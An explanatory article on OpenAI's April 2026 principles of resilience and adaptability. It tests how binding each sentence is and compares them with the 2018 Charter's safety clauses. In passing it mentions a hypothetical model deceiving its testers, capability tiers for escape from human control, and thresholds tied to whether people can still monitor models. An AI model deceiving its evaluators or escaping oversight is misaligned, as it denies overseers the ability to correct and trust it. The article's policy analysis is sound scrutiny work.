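# Resilience and Adaptability as OpenAI's Approach to Safety in Its April 2026 Principles

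## OpenAI, its 2018 Charter and its April 2026 principles

OpenAI is an artificial intelligence company based in San Francisco. It makes the chatbot ChatGPT and the language models behind it. These models learn from very large amounts of text and can then write, answer questions, produce software and carry out tasks on a computer. On 26 April 2026 its chief executive, Sam Altman, set out five principles for the company's work in *Our principles* (2026). Two of them, resilience and adaptability, contain most of what he wrote there about reducing the risks of AI. Under these two principles, OpenAI would release AI in steps, help society build defences, work with governments and other developers on serious problems, and change course as evidence comes in.

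OpenAI published an earlier statement of principles, the Charter, in 2018, when it was a research laboratory that was funded by donations and sold nothing. By the time Altman wrote the April 2026 principles, OpenAI was one of the most valuable private companies in the world.

### The mission and its terms

OpenAI's mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. In the Charter, OpenAI defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition concerns the work a system can do with little supervision, not whether it is conscious or thinks as people do. OpenAI set no threshold for "most" and named no one to decide when a system has met it. Altman repeats the mission in the 2026 principles without defining AGI again.

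Alignment is the work of making an AI system's goals and behaviour match what people intend. When OpenAI (2019) announced its first for-profit company, it listed the dangers it saw: machines pursuing goals that their operators had specified badly, malicious people subverting AI systems already in use, and an economy that grows out of control without improving human lives. Alignment research most directly addresses the first of these. It offers less protection against malicious people, because a system that does what its user intends will carry out harmful intentions too. This is one reason for a developer to also consider how the system is released and how well society can defend itself.

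### The laboratory of 2018 and its Charter

Altman, Elon Musk, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and several others founded OpenAI as a nonprofit in December 2015. OpenAI had 113 employees in 2018, took in about $50 million and spent about $51.5 million, according to *Openai Foundation Fka Openai Inc*, Civic Intelligence's digest of its tax return for that year. Almost all the income came from donations, and $20 million of it was a single pledge from the year before. In the return, OpenAI described its goal as advancing digital intelligence for the benefit of humanity, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". Musk left the board in February 2018, shortly before the Charter appeared.

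The Charter is about a page long and carries no individual's signature. OpenAI presented it as the product of two years' work on strategy, with comments from people inside and outside the organisation. It has four headings:

- Broadly distributed benefits: OpenAI would use any influence it gained over AGI for the good of all, and would avoid uses that harm humanity or unduly concentrate power.
- Long-term safety: OpenAI would do the research needed to make AGI safe, and would stop competing with a safety-conscious project that came close to AGI first, and help it instead.
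- Technical leadership: OpenAI would stay at the front of AI research, on the view that safety advocacy alone would not give it enough influence.
- Cooperative orientation: OpenAI would work with other research and policy institutions and share research that helps society prepare for AGI.

The second and third of these are in tension. OpenAI feared that the last stage of AGI development would become a race with no time for precautions, but it also resolved to be among the front-runners. It tried to resolve this tension by promising to stop competing with a rival and assist it instead. In the Charter, OpenAI also already expected to need "substantial resources" and promised to minimise the conflicts of interest that might follow.

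### From laboratory to business

In March 2019 OpenAI said that the most impressive AI systems used the most computing power, and that it would have to invest billions of dollars in computing, staff and supercomputers over the coming years. Donations on the scale of 2018 could not have paid for that, so OpenAI set up a company, OpenAI LP, beneath the nonprofit. Investors and employees could earn a capped return on their stakes. The cap for the first investors was 100 times the sum they had put in, and anything above the cap would go to the nonprofit.

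OpenAI added protections for the mission to this arrangement. The nonprofit's board controlled the company. Only a minority of its directors could hold a financial stake, and those who did could not vote when investors' interests might conflict with the mission. Every investor and employee signed an agreement that the company's obligation to the Charter came first, even at the cost of their own stake. The new company employed about 100 people and planned to focus on technology, not commercial products. It hoped to wait until it had created safe AGI before working out how to make a return.

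Products came much sooner than that. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and reached $1 billion in revenue within a year of the launch. In November 2023 the nonprofit's board dismissed Altman, citing a lack of confidence in him, but he returned five days later under a reconstructed board. The directors had the legal power to remove the chief executive but could not make their decision last.

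In late 2024 OpenAI proposed to end the nonprofit's control of the business. Former employees and others objected, and asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to intervene. OpenAI dropped that part of the plan, and on 28 October 2025 it completed a restructuring in which the nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, kept control. The business became OpenAI Group PBC, a public benefit corporation, which has a legal duty to advance a stated mission and to consider people other than its shareholders. Ordinary shares replaced the capped returns.

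According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation held 26 per cent of the business when the restructuring closed, Microsoft held roughly 27 per cent, and current and former employees and other investors held the rest. The Foundation controls the business through special voting rights rather than the size of its holding. These rights let it appoint every director of the business and replace any of them at any time. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee oversees safety practices across the whole organisation. The *November Update* from Not For Private Gain, a campaign that had opposed the original proposal, adds that the Foundation has approval rights over safety decisions and can halt the release of a model.

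A charity can therefore formally stop one of the world's largest AI developers from releasing a product, but it is harder to say how freely it would use that power. At the restructuring, all the Foundation's directors except the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, also sat on the board of the business, and OpenAI promised only that a second director would step back within a year. Altman sits on both boards. The Foundation's wealth also depends on the company's share price, and it has a right to further shares if that price grows more than tenfold over fifteen years. Bret Taylor, who chairs the board, argues in *Built to benefit everyone* (2025) that this link is a strength, because a more successful company will leave the nonprofit more to spend on good works, beginning with a $25 billion commitment to health and to what he calls AI resilience. The link also gives the Foundation a financial reason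 to avoid a long delay to an important product.

The nonprofit itself had become very small in the meantime. ProPublica's *Openai Inc*, which collects its tax filings, lists revenue of $11,728 for 2021 and assets of under $15 million at the end of 2024. A year later, the nonprofit's interest in the business was worth about $167 billion, according to a *New York Times* report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). Nearly all of that is stock and rights to stock, so the Foundation can spend it only as it turns shares into cash.

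The business had grown just as fast. On 31 March 2026, less than four weeks before Altman's post, OpenAI (2026) announced that investors had committed $122 billion at a valuation of $852 billion. It reported more than 900 million weekly ChatGPT users and revenue of $2 billion a month. It had about 4,500 staff and planned to reach 8,000 by the end of the year, according to a *Financial Times* report carried in Republic World's *OpenAI to Nearly Double Workforce To 8,000 By End-2026*. By November the valuation had reached $1.25 trillion, revenue was running at about $50 billion a year, and a stock market listing was planned for 2027, according to Deutscher's *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (2026). That revenue, which comes from customers, is a thousand times OpenAI's 2018 income, which came from donors.

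### The principles of April 2026

Altman alone signed the 2026 text, though he wrote it as "we" throughout. It has five numbered principles:

1. Democratization: OpenAI will resist the concentration of power in a few hands, and wants democratic processes to shape the key decisions about AI.
2. Empowerment: users should have wide freedom in how they use AI, within limits that keep harm to a minimum.
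3. Universal prosperity: everyone should share in the wealth that AI creates, which Altman thinks will take far more computing infrastructure and perhaps new economic models.
4. Resilience: OpenAI will work with other companies, governments and society on the new risks that AI brings, since no laboratory can deal with them alone.
5. Adaptability: OpenAI will revise its positions as it learns, and will be open about changes to its operating principles.

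The fourth principle builds on what OpenAI calls iterative deployment, the practice of releasing AI systems in steps so that the developer and society can learn from each one before the next. Altman adds societal resilience, meaning society's ability to prevent, withstand and recover from harm done with or by AI. Taylor had already argued that AI needs a protective layer like the cybersecurity industry that the internet needed to protect power grids, hospitals and banks.

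One of Altman's examples, a future model that could help somebody create a new pathogen, shows how these ideas differ. Work on the model itself might make it refuse to help. Releasing models in steps might reveal attempts at misuse while the models were still too weak to help much. A resilient society would have countermeasures that work against many pathogens, including new ones, and these would still help if the model's refusals failed or if the dangerous model came from another developer. Altman presents resilience as an addition to technical work on safety and alignment, which he says OpenAI must continue.

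Journalists comparing the two documents noticed a change of emphasis. Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing*, described OpenAI as less concerned with AGI and more concerned with distributing its technology widely. The heise article *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) found the new text more personal and political than the Charter, and suggested that the new text's stand against concentrated power might be a response to political pressure and approaching regulation.

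The timing of the post encouraged such readings. It appeared on a Sunday, the day before jury selection began in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Altman and Brockman. Musk, who by then owned a rival AI developer, accused Altman of betraying OpenAI's nonprofit mission and of deceiving him into putting in millions, according to DW's *Musk vs. OpenAI trial gets underway* (2026). Altman and Brockman came to court that Monday to watch the judge seat nine jurors, which Bloomberg Government's *Musk v. Altman Jurors ‘Rose Up to the Plate,’ Judge Seats Nine* (2026) called unusual for well-known technology executives. Altman's post does not mention the case, and there is no public evidence that he chose the date because of it. Still, a public statement about sharing power and benefiting humanity was convenient for a company about to defend itself against the charge of abandoning those aims.

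On 18 May, after three weeks of testimony and two hours of deliberation, the jury in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI found that he had sued too late, as Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026) reported. The jurors did not rule on whether OpenAI had violated its original nonprofit purpose.

Other events that month were more closely related to safety. In *Sam Altman Wrote OpenAI’s Principles. The Timing Is Hard to Ignore*, Harvey (2026) pointed to a *New Yorker* investigation, published about three weeks before the post, that reported allegations that Altman had misled the board about internal safety procedures. Harvey also noted that, the day before the post, Altman apologized to the people of Tumbler Ridge, a town in British Columbia where an attacker had carried out a mass shooting in February. OpenAI had flagged the attacker's ChatGPT conversations and banned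 the account months before the shooting, but had not told the police.

### Questions for a judge of the approach

Harvey thought the post was most useful as a standard by which regulators and users could judge OpenAI's later decisions. Altman wrote that the company deserves "an enormous amount of scrutiny". To scrutinize it, outsiders have to establish what the two safety principles promise and whether the wording is firm enough for them to tell when OpenAI has broken a promise. They can also compare the principles with the Charter to see which of the Charter's safety commitments OpenAI kept, weakened or dropped as it grew from a laboratory of about a hundred people into a company worth over a trillion dollars.

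Releasing AI in steps reduces risk only if people learn enough from one system before the next arrives, and stronger defences help only if society can build them about as fast as the dangers grow. Cooperation requires willing governments and rivals. Whether OpenAI follows these methods needs to be examined separately from whether they work. The best evidence of its conduct will come from cases in which acting on the principles would have meant losing revenue or its place at the front of the field.

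## What the two principles commit OpenAI to

Altman devotes nine sentences to resilience and eight to adaptability. Some are forecasts, some are beliefs about how AI and society work, and others are intentions, meaning things OpenAI says it needs to do or is already doing. A commitment is a promise that OpenAI will do something, which gives outsiders grounds to complain if it does not.

Five questions help show how firmly each sentence commits OpenAI: who acts, what they will do, what triggers the action, who decides whether the trigger has occurred and whether the response is good enough, and what would show that OpenAI had broken its word. A statement can be worth making even if some of these questions have no answer. But if the last one has none, nobody outside the company can establish that OpenAI broke its word.

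### The seventeen sentences

Altman opens the resilience passage by predicting that AI will bring new risks, and promises that OpenAI "will work with" other companies, governments and society to solve them. He also promises "significant use of our Foundation's resources" for this work. He then says he believes no AI laboratory can ensure a good future alone, and gives the examples of pathogens and cybersecurity. Both examples contain the words "we need", but "we" has a different meaning in each. A society-wide defence against pathogens is a job for everybody, so Altman assigns OpenAI no task of its own there. In the cybersecurity example, "we" must include OpenAI, because Altman wants to train models to help everyone write more secure software, and only an AI developer can train models.

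On iterative deployment, Altman then states the belief that society has to contend with each new level of AI capability and that this takes time. He does not turn this into a promise, such as a minimum period between major releases.

He also says that resilience is not OpenAI's "only safety strategy", and that the company must also make safe systems and "continue to do great work on technical alignment". This rules out the reading that OpenAI now means to leave safety to everyone else. But he gives no measure of "great work", so reporters can't test this intention as they could test an earlier promise that included a number. OpenAI once promised a fifth of its computing power to a team working on the alignment of very powerful AI. The company dissolved the team before it had finished, and the team received far less than the promised share, according to the *New Yorker* investigation that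 Harvey summarises.

At the end of the resilience passage, Altman says he expects periods when OpenAI must work with others on serious problems before going further.

The adaptability passage commits OpenAI to less. Altman believes the company must be ready to update its positions as it learns, and he promises transparency when its operating principles change. He can imagine giving up some of users' freedom for more resilience. He predicts more surprises and AI behaviour that becomes harder to foresee. He writes that OpenAI deals with this uncertainty by advancing capabilities carefully, releasing systems in steps and learning from their use. The passage ends with two sentences about GPT-2, an early language model whose release led OpenAI to iterative deployment.

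The seventeen sentences comprise seven beliefs, four forecasts, three intentions and three commitments. Several fit two categories and are counted by their most binding part, though a reader could reasonably move one or two. The table covers the eight sentences in which OpenAI acts or expects to act. The other nine describe the world, the past or the needs of society, and don't commit OpenAI to anything.

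| What they will do | Kind | Who acts | What triggers it | Who decides | What would show it broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work with companies, governments and society to solve new risks | Commitment | OpenAI | New risks from AI | Not stated | Only a near-total lack of joint work |
| Make significant use of the Foundation's resources | Commitment | OpenAI and its Foundation | Nothing; it applies now | Not stated | Spending too small for anyone to call significant |
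| Be transparent about changes to operating principles | Commitment | OpenAI | A change of principle | Not stated | A change that OpenAI hid or did not explain |
| Use models quickly to secure software and infrastructure | Intention | OpenAI, at least in part | Models' growing skill in cybersecurity | Not stated | Strong new models with no matching defensive work |
| Make safe systems and continue alignment work | Intention | OpenAI | Nothing; it applies now | Not stated | An end to alignment research |
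| Advance carefully, release in steps and learn | Intention | OpenAI | Nothing; it applies now | Not stated | A large leap released all at once |
| Collaborate on serious problems before proceeding | Forecast | OpenAI, governments, international agencies, other AGI developers | "Serious" problems, with no definition | Not stated | Nothing definite |
| Trade some empowerment for more resilience | Forecast | OpenAI | Not stated | Not stated | Nothing; Altman only imagines it |

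Altman names no judge for any of these, which leaves OpenAI to judge itself unless a law or another document provides otherwise.

### The collaboration sentence

Altman suggests only once in the two passages that OpenAI might have to wait. He expects "periods where we need to collaborate" with other AGI efforts, governments and international agencies to make sure that OpenAI has "sufficiently solved serious alignment, safety, or societal problems before proceeding further".

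OpenAI cannot do this alone, and Altman does not explain what would happen if any of the partners refused. OpenAI might wait until somebody agreed to help, or conclude that it had tried and carry on.

What OpenAI would have to do is equally unclear. Collaboration could mean a joint research programme with shared access to models, or a few meetings. "Proceeding further with our work" could include training more capable models, which OpenAI would then have to stop until it and its partners had dealt with the problem. The phrase could also refer only to releasing a model, in which case OpenAI could continue training and delay only the release.

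The collaboration sentence sets no trigger beyond the word "serious", such as a score on a test of dangerous abilities or a certain kind of incident. In the Charter's stop-and-assist clause, OpenAI promised to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that came close to AGI first. There it at least wrote "we commit" and gave a sample condition of a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

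It is also unclear who would decide that OpenAI and its partners had "sufficiently solved" a problem. It could be OpenAI alone or all the partners together. This matters because a government with a say in the decision could delay a product that OpenAI wanted to sell.

Suppose OpenAI found a new model deceiving its testers and kept training it without consulting anyone. Altman's wording would allow the company to reply that the problem was not serious, that its own engineers had sufficiently solved it, or that this was not one of the periods he had in mind. And because "we expect" is a forecast rather than a promise, OpenAI could go for years without any such period and not break its word.

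OpenAI has tried to define similar language elsewhere. Its Preparedness Framework sets out which safeguards a model needs based on its dangerous capabilities. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI announced stronger requirements for what it means to "sufficiently minimize" severe risks. Altman could have referred to those requirements, or promised similar ones for "sufficiently solved".

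Other statements by OpenAI fill some of the gaps. Five months before Altman's post, the company wrote in *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) that safety research could help the world decide whether the whole field should slow down as it approached AI capable of recursive self-improvement, or helping to build its own successors. It added that nobody should deploy superintelligent systems without being able to "robustly align and control them". This condition is firmer than anything in the collaboration sentence because it sets a requirement for a specific act, deployment.

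In *Built for broad benefit* (June 2026), Altman and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, called for an international organisation to coordinate the leading AI projects, with the ability to slow frontier development "when needed". Such a body could serve as the judge that the principles lack, but they did not specify when a slowdown would be needed.

OpenAI came closer to a trigger in September. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, it proposed that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for success. Ideally, the documentation would amount to a safety case, an evidence-based argument about risk like those used in the aviation and nuclear industries. The proposal gives "proceeding further" a concrete meaning (continuing a training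 run) and a concrete condition (producing the documentation). However, OpenAI described full safety cases as an aspiration and was still working on a framework for them.

On 30 November, seven months after the collaboration sentence, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed in *People must remain in control of the future* that developers limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. A developer would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each threshold. They suggested measuring progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, and basing the first threshold on whether people can still monitor what models do. This was a way to define a trigger, but as Constantin (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, they did not propose where to set the first limit, who would check compliance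 or what would happen to a developer that broke the rules.

### Transparency and the Foundation's money

The promise to be transparent about "when, how, and why our operating principles change" does better on the five questions. It requires OpenAI to disclose three things whenever it changes a principle. If OpenAI changed a principle without announcing it, or announced the change without giving a reason, anyone comparing the old text with the new one could see the breach.

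The promise is still narrow. It does not prevent any change, so OpenAI could abandon resilience tomorrow and keep its word by explaining why. Altman does not say whether OpenAI would explain a change before or after making it. He also does not define "operating principles," so it is unclear whether the promise covers the Preparedness Framework or only his five principles.

The Charter already poses a problem for this promise. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which allowed OpenAI's restructuring to go ahead, requires the business to publish the Charter as a description of the principles it will use to carry out its mission. An audit by Not For Private Gain (2026) found the Charter still on OpenAI's website in September 2026, but Altman does not mention it. If the Charter still applies in full, OpenAI has two sets of principles and no rule for choosing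 between them. If the 2026 principles have replaced any part of it, Altman has not explained how or why, as he promises to do for future changes.

The promise about money is vague because Altman writes "significant" without giving a sum, share or date. He also writes of "our Foundation", although he is only one of the directors who decide how to spend its money. A month earlier, Taylor (2026) had announced in *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* that the Foundation expected to invest at least $1 billion over the next year in four areas: life sciences and curing diseases, jobs and economic impact, AI resilience, and community programmes. Taylor did not say how much of that would go to resilience.

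The Foundation planned to begin its AI resilience work with biosecurity, the safety of AI models, and the effects of AI on children and young people. Biosecurity matches Altman's pathogen example, but his other example, cybersecurity, was not one of the initial areas.

A billion dollars a year is a great deal for most charities, but Not For Private Gain found that it came to less than 1 per cent of the Foundation's holding of roughly $200 billion, most of it in stock. American law would require a private foundation to pay out 5 per cent. The billion dollars also covers all four areas, so a published annual figure for resilience alone would be the simplest way to test the promise.

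### Caution and users' freedom

Altman makes another safety promise under empowerment, the principle about users' freedom. He writes that OpenAI has a responsibility to minimise harm, including catastrophes, local harms and damage to society as a whole. When the company is unsure of a risk, it will err "on the side of caution" and relax its rules as it gathers evidence.

Under Altman's rule, OpenAI should impose a restriction when it is uncertain and may loosen it when evidence supports doing so. This is firmer than most of what he writes about adaptability, because OpenAI would break the rule if it removed a restriction without supporting evidence. But Altman does not say how much evidence is enough or promise to publish it, so outsiders might never learn whether OpenAI had any.

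The rule covers only loosening limits. Altman describes the reverse under adaptability, where he can imagine periods when OpenAI would have to "trade off some empowerment for more resilience". Both could apply to a model that is good at finding software flaws. OpenAI might at first let only vetted security teams use its full abilities, then open them to everyone after seeing little misuse. If a later model found flaws faster than anybody could repair them, OpenAI might restrict access again while defenders caught up.

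Restrictions can also damage resilience. Altman wants people to use capable models to protect software and infrastructure, and a blanket restriction would take these tools from defenders as well as attackers. In its public policy agenda of 3 June, OpenAI (2026) supported wider "trusted access" to AI tools for cyber defence. Trusted access could keep these tools available to defenders while limiting what the general public can do with them.

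Altman's wording favours loosening limits over tightening them. He says OpenAI's responsibility "will" lead it to start cautiously and relax later, but says only that he "can imagine" a later return to tighter limits. He does not offer to trade universal prosperity for resilience, and is "quite confident" that it will remain important. Under that principle he defends OpenAI's huge purchases of computing power. He therefore explicitly offers to give up only some of users' freedom for resilience, and none of the company's growth. Only the sentence on collaboration hints at slower development.

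### The shorter versions

In the June policy agenda, OpenAI reduced each of the five principles to a single sentence. Under resilience, it kept the promise to work with others to solve new risks, the only one of the three commitments in Altman's two passages to remain. It left out the Foundation's resources, the need for technical alignment and the collaboration sentence. Under adaptability, it kept the belief in updating positions but dropped the transparency promise and the trade-off with empowerment. It also dropped the rule about caution under uncertainty.

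OpenAI shortened the two principles again in *Our approach to public policy*. It changed "solve" to "address" when describing its work with others on new risks, and addressing a risk is easier than solving it. It also replaced being "prepared to update our positions" with "updating our approaches".

The summary left out the parts that could require OpenAI to spend money or time, though any summary has to omit things and there is no sign that OpenAI withdrew them. The same policy agenda is much more specific about what governments should do. For instance, OpenAI asked Congress to require the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body, to evaluate the most capable models. That request is clear about who would do what, but the duty would fall first on the government.

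### Guidance and binding rules

Critics saw the looseness as useful to OpenAI. The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles* treated the post partly as a rationale for the company's business decisions, and observed that under adaptability Altman "explicitly reserves the right to change course". It also noted that he contrasts control by a few companies with access for everyone, but does not mention a market of many competing providers. In that framing, OpenAI could remain a central provider and still present itself as spreading power. TechRadar, in *We will learn quickly and course-correct*, also thought the new wording gave OpenAI more leeway than before.

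The point about business decisions applies best to universal prosperity, where Altman openly defends buying computing power on a scale that looks "weird" beside the company's revenue. A principle can justify a profitable decision and still be sound, so a better test is whether it could ever count against one. The rule about caution could, and so could the sentence about collaboration if read strictly.

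A developer that learns from evidence has to be free to revise its positions, but that freedom also lets OpenAI change course because a rival is catching up. Only the promise to explain "why" helps outsiders distinguish between these reasons, and they would be relying on OpenAI's own account of its motives.

In the company's defence, a short statement of principles can guide people's judgement in cases that nobody foresaw, and OpenAI has other documents for the detailed rules. A month after Altman's post, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks, and published a second set of rules to meet new laws in California and the European Union.

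These newer rules, in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, answer most of the five questions. The severe harms they cover include more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. OpenAI sorts models into three tiers of capability for cyberattacks, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and for escape from human control. If a model still poses an unacceptable risk after safeguards, OpenAI does not deploy it until it has taken further measures. OpenAI still relies on a "holistic judgment" of the evidence to decide whether a model has reached a threshold, but an outsider can see what the company must decide and what follows from each decision.

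The California Attorney General also secured oversight of some of these decisions. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee may halt releases even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow them. On safety and security, the business's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified in the Musk trial that the committee had twice formally requested model delays, according to Not For Private Gain.

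The same audit found weaknesses in this defence. California can fine OpenAI up to $1 million for each violation of the *Frontier Governance Framework*, but Not For Private Gain judged its rules weaker than the Preparedness Framework's. For example, only the Preparedness Framework requires OpenAI to stop further development when a model reaches a critical level of dangerous capability. OpenAI had not updated that framework since April 2025, despite planning to review it at least once a year. By September 2026, OpenAI had designated a forthcoming model, Astra, as having critical cyber capabilities, although the framework did not yet set out the safeguards such a model would need.

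Harvey welcomed Altman's post as a standard for judging OpenAI, but also wondered whether the company that wrote the standard was best placed to enforce it. The committee and California's law at least partly answer that question for the release of a dangerous model. They don't answer it for the collaboration sentence, because their rules are triggered by what OpenAI does with its own models and don't specify when it should wait for governments or rivals.

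## How the safety passages differ from the 2018 Charter

In the 2018 Charter's stop-and-assist clause, OpenAI named a situation in which it would give way to a rival. Altman makes no such promise in the 2026 principles, which also omit several of the Charter's other safety clauses. OpenAI has not, however, publicly withdrawn the Charter.

### Clause by clause

Six clauses in the Charter are about safety or about OpenAI's place in the field as a means to safety. The 2026 principles keep one in weaker words, change another, and have no counterpart to the remaining four.

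| Charter clause | OpenAI's promise or aim in 2018 | Nearest wording in 2026 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research to make AGI safe | Do "the research required to make AGI safe" | Make safe systems and continue "great work on technical alignment" | Kept, in weaker words |
| Spreading that research | Get the AI community to adopt it widely | None | Absent |
| Stop-and-assist | Stop competing with a safety-conscious project that nears AGI first, and help it | None; OpenAI expects periods of collaboration | Absent |
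| Leadership in capabilities | Be at the cutting edge, so as to have influence | None; OpenAI advances capabilities "carefully" | Absent |
| Cooperation with other institutions | Cooperate with research and policy institutions | Work with companies, governments and society, and at times with other AGI efforts | Changed |
| Sharing safety work | Give more weight to sharing safety, policy and standards research | None | Absent |

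In 2018, OpenAI committed to doing whatever safety research AGI would require. If AGI turned out unsafe, OpenAI would have fallen short of that commitment, even if its alignment work was "great". Altman's wording is broader in one respect, because he wants OpenAI's systems in general to be safe, while the Charter's research clause covers only AGI.

The Charter's clauses about sharing safety work with others matter because a safety method protects people only if the developer of the model uses it. In the Charter, OpenAI expected growing safety and security concerns to reduce its general publishing and make sharing safety research more important. Altman does not include sharing safety research among the 2026 principles, though this is no evidence that OpenAI has stopped publishing it. He does want OpenAI's models to help secure open-source software, which would protect people who never use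 OpenAI's products but would not teach other developers how to make their own models safe.

In 2018 OpenAI was a laboratory and planned to cooperate mainly with other research and policy institutions. Altman adds companies, governments and international agencies, which can do things a research institute cannot. For example, a rival company can hold back a model, and a government can pass a law. But OpenAI was more ambitious in the Charter about how long cooperation would last. It hoped to create a global community to work on the challenges of AGI, whereas Altman expects only "periods" of collaboration with other AGI developers.

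In 2018, OpenAI argued that it had to lead the field in order to make AGI safe. Altman does not make that argument in the April 2026 principles. He justifies the company's purchases of computing power as a way to increase prosperity.

### The race and the need to lead

In the Charter, OpenAI worried that late-stage AGI development would become "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". The first developer to reach AGI might gain an enormous advantage, so delays matter more as AGI gets closer. A developer that spends three months testing a system for hidden faults could lose to one that spends none. All developers might cut their tests short, even if each would prefer to be careful. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, raised a similar concern in 2026 as an expert witness for Musk, when he testified that the "winner take all" struggle over AI is itself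 a threat to humanity, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*.

OpenAI argued that it needed to be a leading developer to have enough influence, because "policy and safety advocacy alone would be insufficient". An organisation that only studies safety or lobbies governments has to persuade the developers of the strongest systems to listen. A leading developer can decide for itself what to test, what to release and when to stop, and can show rivals that a precaution is practical.

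However, trying to lead makes the race worse, because each new front-runner gives the others another reason to hurry. Staying in front also takes a great deal of money, and the investors who provide it expect the company to keep growing. When a pause would do the most good, OpenAI would have strong rivals and investors who stood to lose from pausing.

The stop-and-assist clause was meant to resolve this. OpenAI would compete while the outcome was uncertain, but once a suitable rival was about to succeed, it would stop competing and help that rival. This would remove one competitor from the race just when precautions mattered most. The clause is consistent with OpenAI's statement elsewhere in the Charter that it would consider its mission fulfilled if its work helped others build safe and beneficial AGI. Altman left both out of the 2026 principles.

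But the clause helps only when a careful competitor is visibly ahead of OpenAI. If OpenAI leads, the clause doesn't require it to do anything, and the Charter can't oblige a rival to step aside. If three developers are level, none of them is clearly about to build AGI first, so all three can keep racing.

### Stepping aside or working together

The sentence on collaboration in the 2026 principles comes closest to replacing the 2018 Charter's stop-and-assist clause. The two differ in what would trigger them, whom OpenAI would work with and what OpenAI would have to do.

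OpenAI's 2018 example of a trigger was a rival with a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years. This is far more definite than the "serious" problems in Altman's sentence, but it would be hard to apply because OpenAI would have to estimate the progress of a rival whose best work might be secret. It would also have to decide what counted as AGI, a term to which it had given a second meaning in its business dealings.

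Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, traces the history of an agreement under which Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once AGI arrived. In 2023 the two companies reportedly defined AGI for this purpose as systems able to earn about $100 billion in profits for OpenAI's earliest investors. In October 2025 they agreed that an independent panel of experts would verify any OpenAI announcement that it had reached AGI. On 27 April 2026, the day after Altman's post, OpenAI announced new terms under which its payments to Microsoft no longer depended on technological progress, and Willison concluded that the AGI clause was dead. Even while the Microsoft agreement provided for an outside panel, the Charter named nobody to judge whether a rival was close to AGI.

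The partner in the Charter is a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project", but OpenAI defined neither term. A generous reading of "value-aligned" covers any developer that wants AGI to benefit humanity, while a strict one might exclude a company that answers to investors or would share AGI less widely than OpenAI would like. OpenAI would choose the reading itself, and choosing the generous one could mean losing the race. Altman's sentence has no such test, so OpenAI could collaborate with a developer whose values it distrusted. That may be the developer whose cooperation it most needs.

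The two differ most in the action they require. In the Charter, OpenAI promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" the other project, and left the details to "case-by-case agreements". This might mean ending its own training runs, withdrawing products or lending staff and computers. Any of these would mean that OpenAI gave up its chance to be first. The collaboration sentence doesn't require anyone to stop competing, and OpenAI would carry on with its work once it and its partners had dealt with the problem.

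If a rival with a good safety record were eighteen months from AGI and OpenAI were three years away, the Charter would require OpenAI to stop competing and help the rival. Under the 2026 principles, OpenAI could keep competing, provided it saw no serious unsolved problem. If OpenAI were instead ahead and could no longer reliably monitor its newest model, the stop-and-assist clause would not apply, but Altman's sentence would fit the case well. Altman therefore addresses a danger that the Charter's clause misses, that OpenAI itself might be moving too fast. But his wording is much weaker, and he could have added the new promise without dropping the older one.

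### Word counts and press comparisons

Much of the press coverage in April 2026 relied on a Business Insider comparison, which index.vn's *OpenAI updates guiding principles with three key changes since the 2018 version* (2026) reproduces. The comparison's best-known finding was that "AGI" appears 12 times in the Charter and twice in the new principles. Digital Today's *OpenAI revamps operating principles for first time in 6 years* repeated these figures, which are correct. Counts of other words are more mixed.

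| Word or phrase | 2018 Charter (about 430 words) | 2026 principles (about 1,100 words) |
|---|---|---|
| AGI | 12 | 2 |
| safe | 2 | 1 |
| safety | 6 | 2 |
| alignment | 0 | 2 |
| harm, harms | 1 | 3 |
| commit, committed | 5 | 1 |
| we will | 3 | 6 |

The words "safe" and "safety" appear a total of eight times in the Charter and three times in the 2026 Principles, which are more than twice as long. Relative to length, OpenAI used them about seven times as often in 2018. The emphasis changed, but these counts do not measure how much OpenAI promised. One of the eight uses is in the remark that safety advocacy is insufficient, which is an argument for building more capable AI. Another is in "safety-conscious", which describes a rival.

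Altman often writes about safety without using the word, such as when he discusses preventing catastrophic harm, erring on the side of caution, defending against new pathogens and securing critical infrastructure. He also uses "superintelligence" and "truly general AI" once each, so counting only "AGI" exaggerates how far he has moved away from the subject of AGI, and word counts don't show how OpenAI behaves.

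Business Insider also called the new text a "180-degree shift" on collaboration and on avoiding competition with rivals. It was right that the promise to step aside is missing, but wrong to call this a reversal. OpenAI did not avoid competition in 2018, when it insisted on being at the cutting edge and promised to stop competing only under particular conditions. Cooperation with rivals also remains in the 2026 text. Altman promises to work with other companies on new risks, and he names "other AGI efforts" among those with whom OpenAI may need to solve serious problems. Business Insider's conclusion that OpenAI would now put competitiveness ahead of AI for everyone has little support in the text, because Altman does not discuss competition.

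Desmarais gave a more accurate account because she reported both that the promise to step aside was missing and that OpenAI expected to work with governments and other AGI projects.

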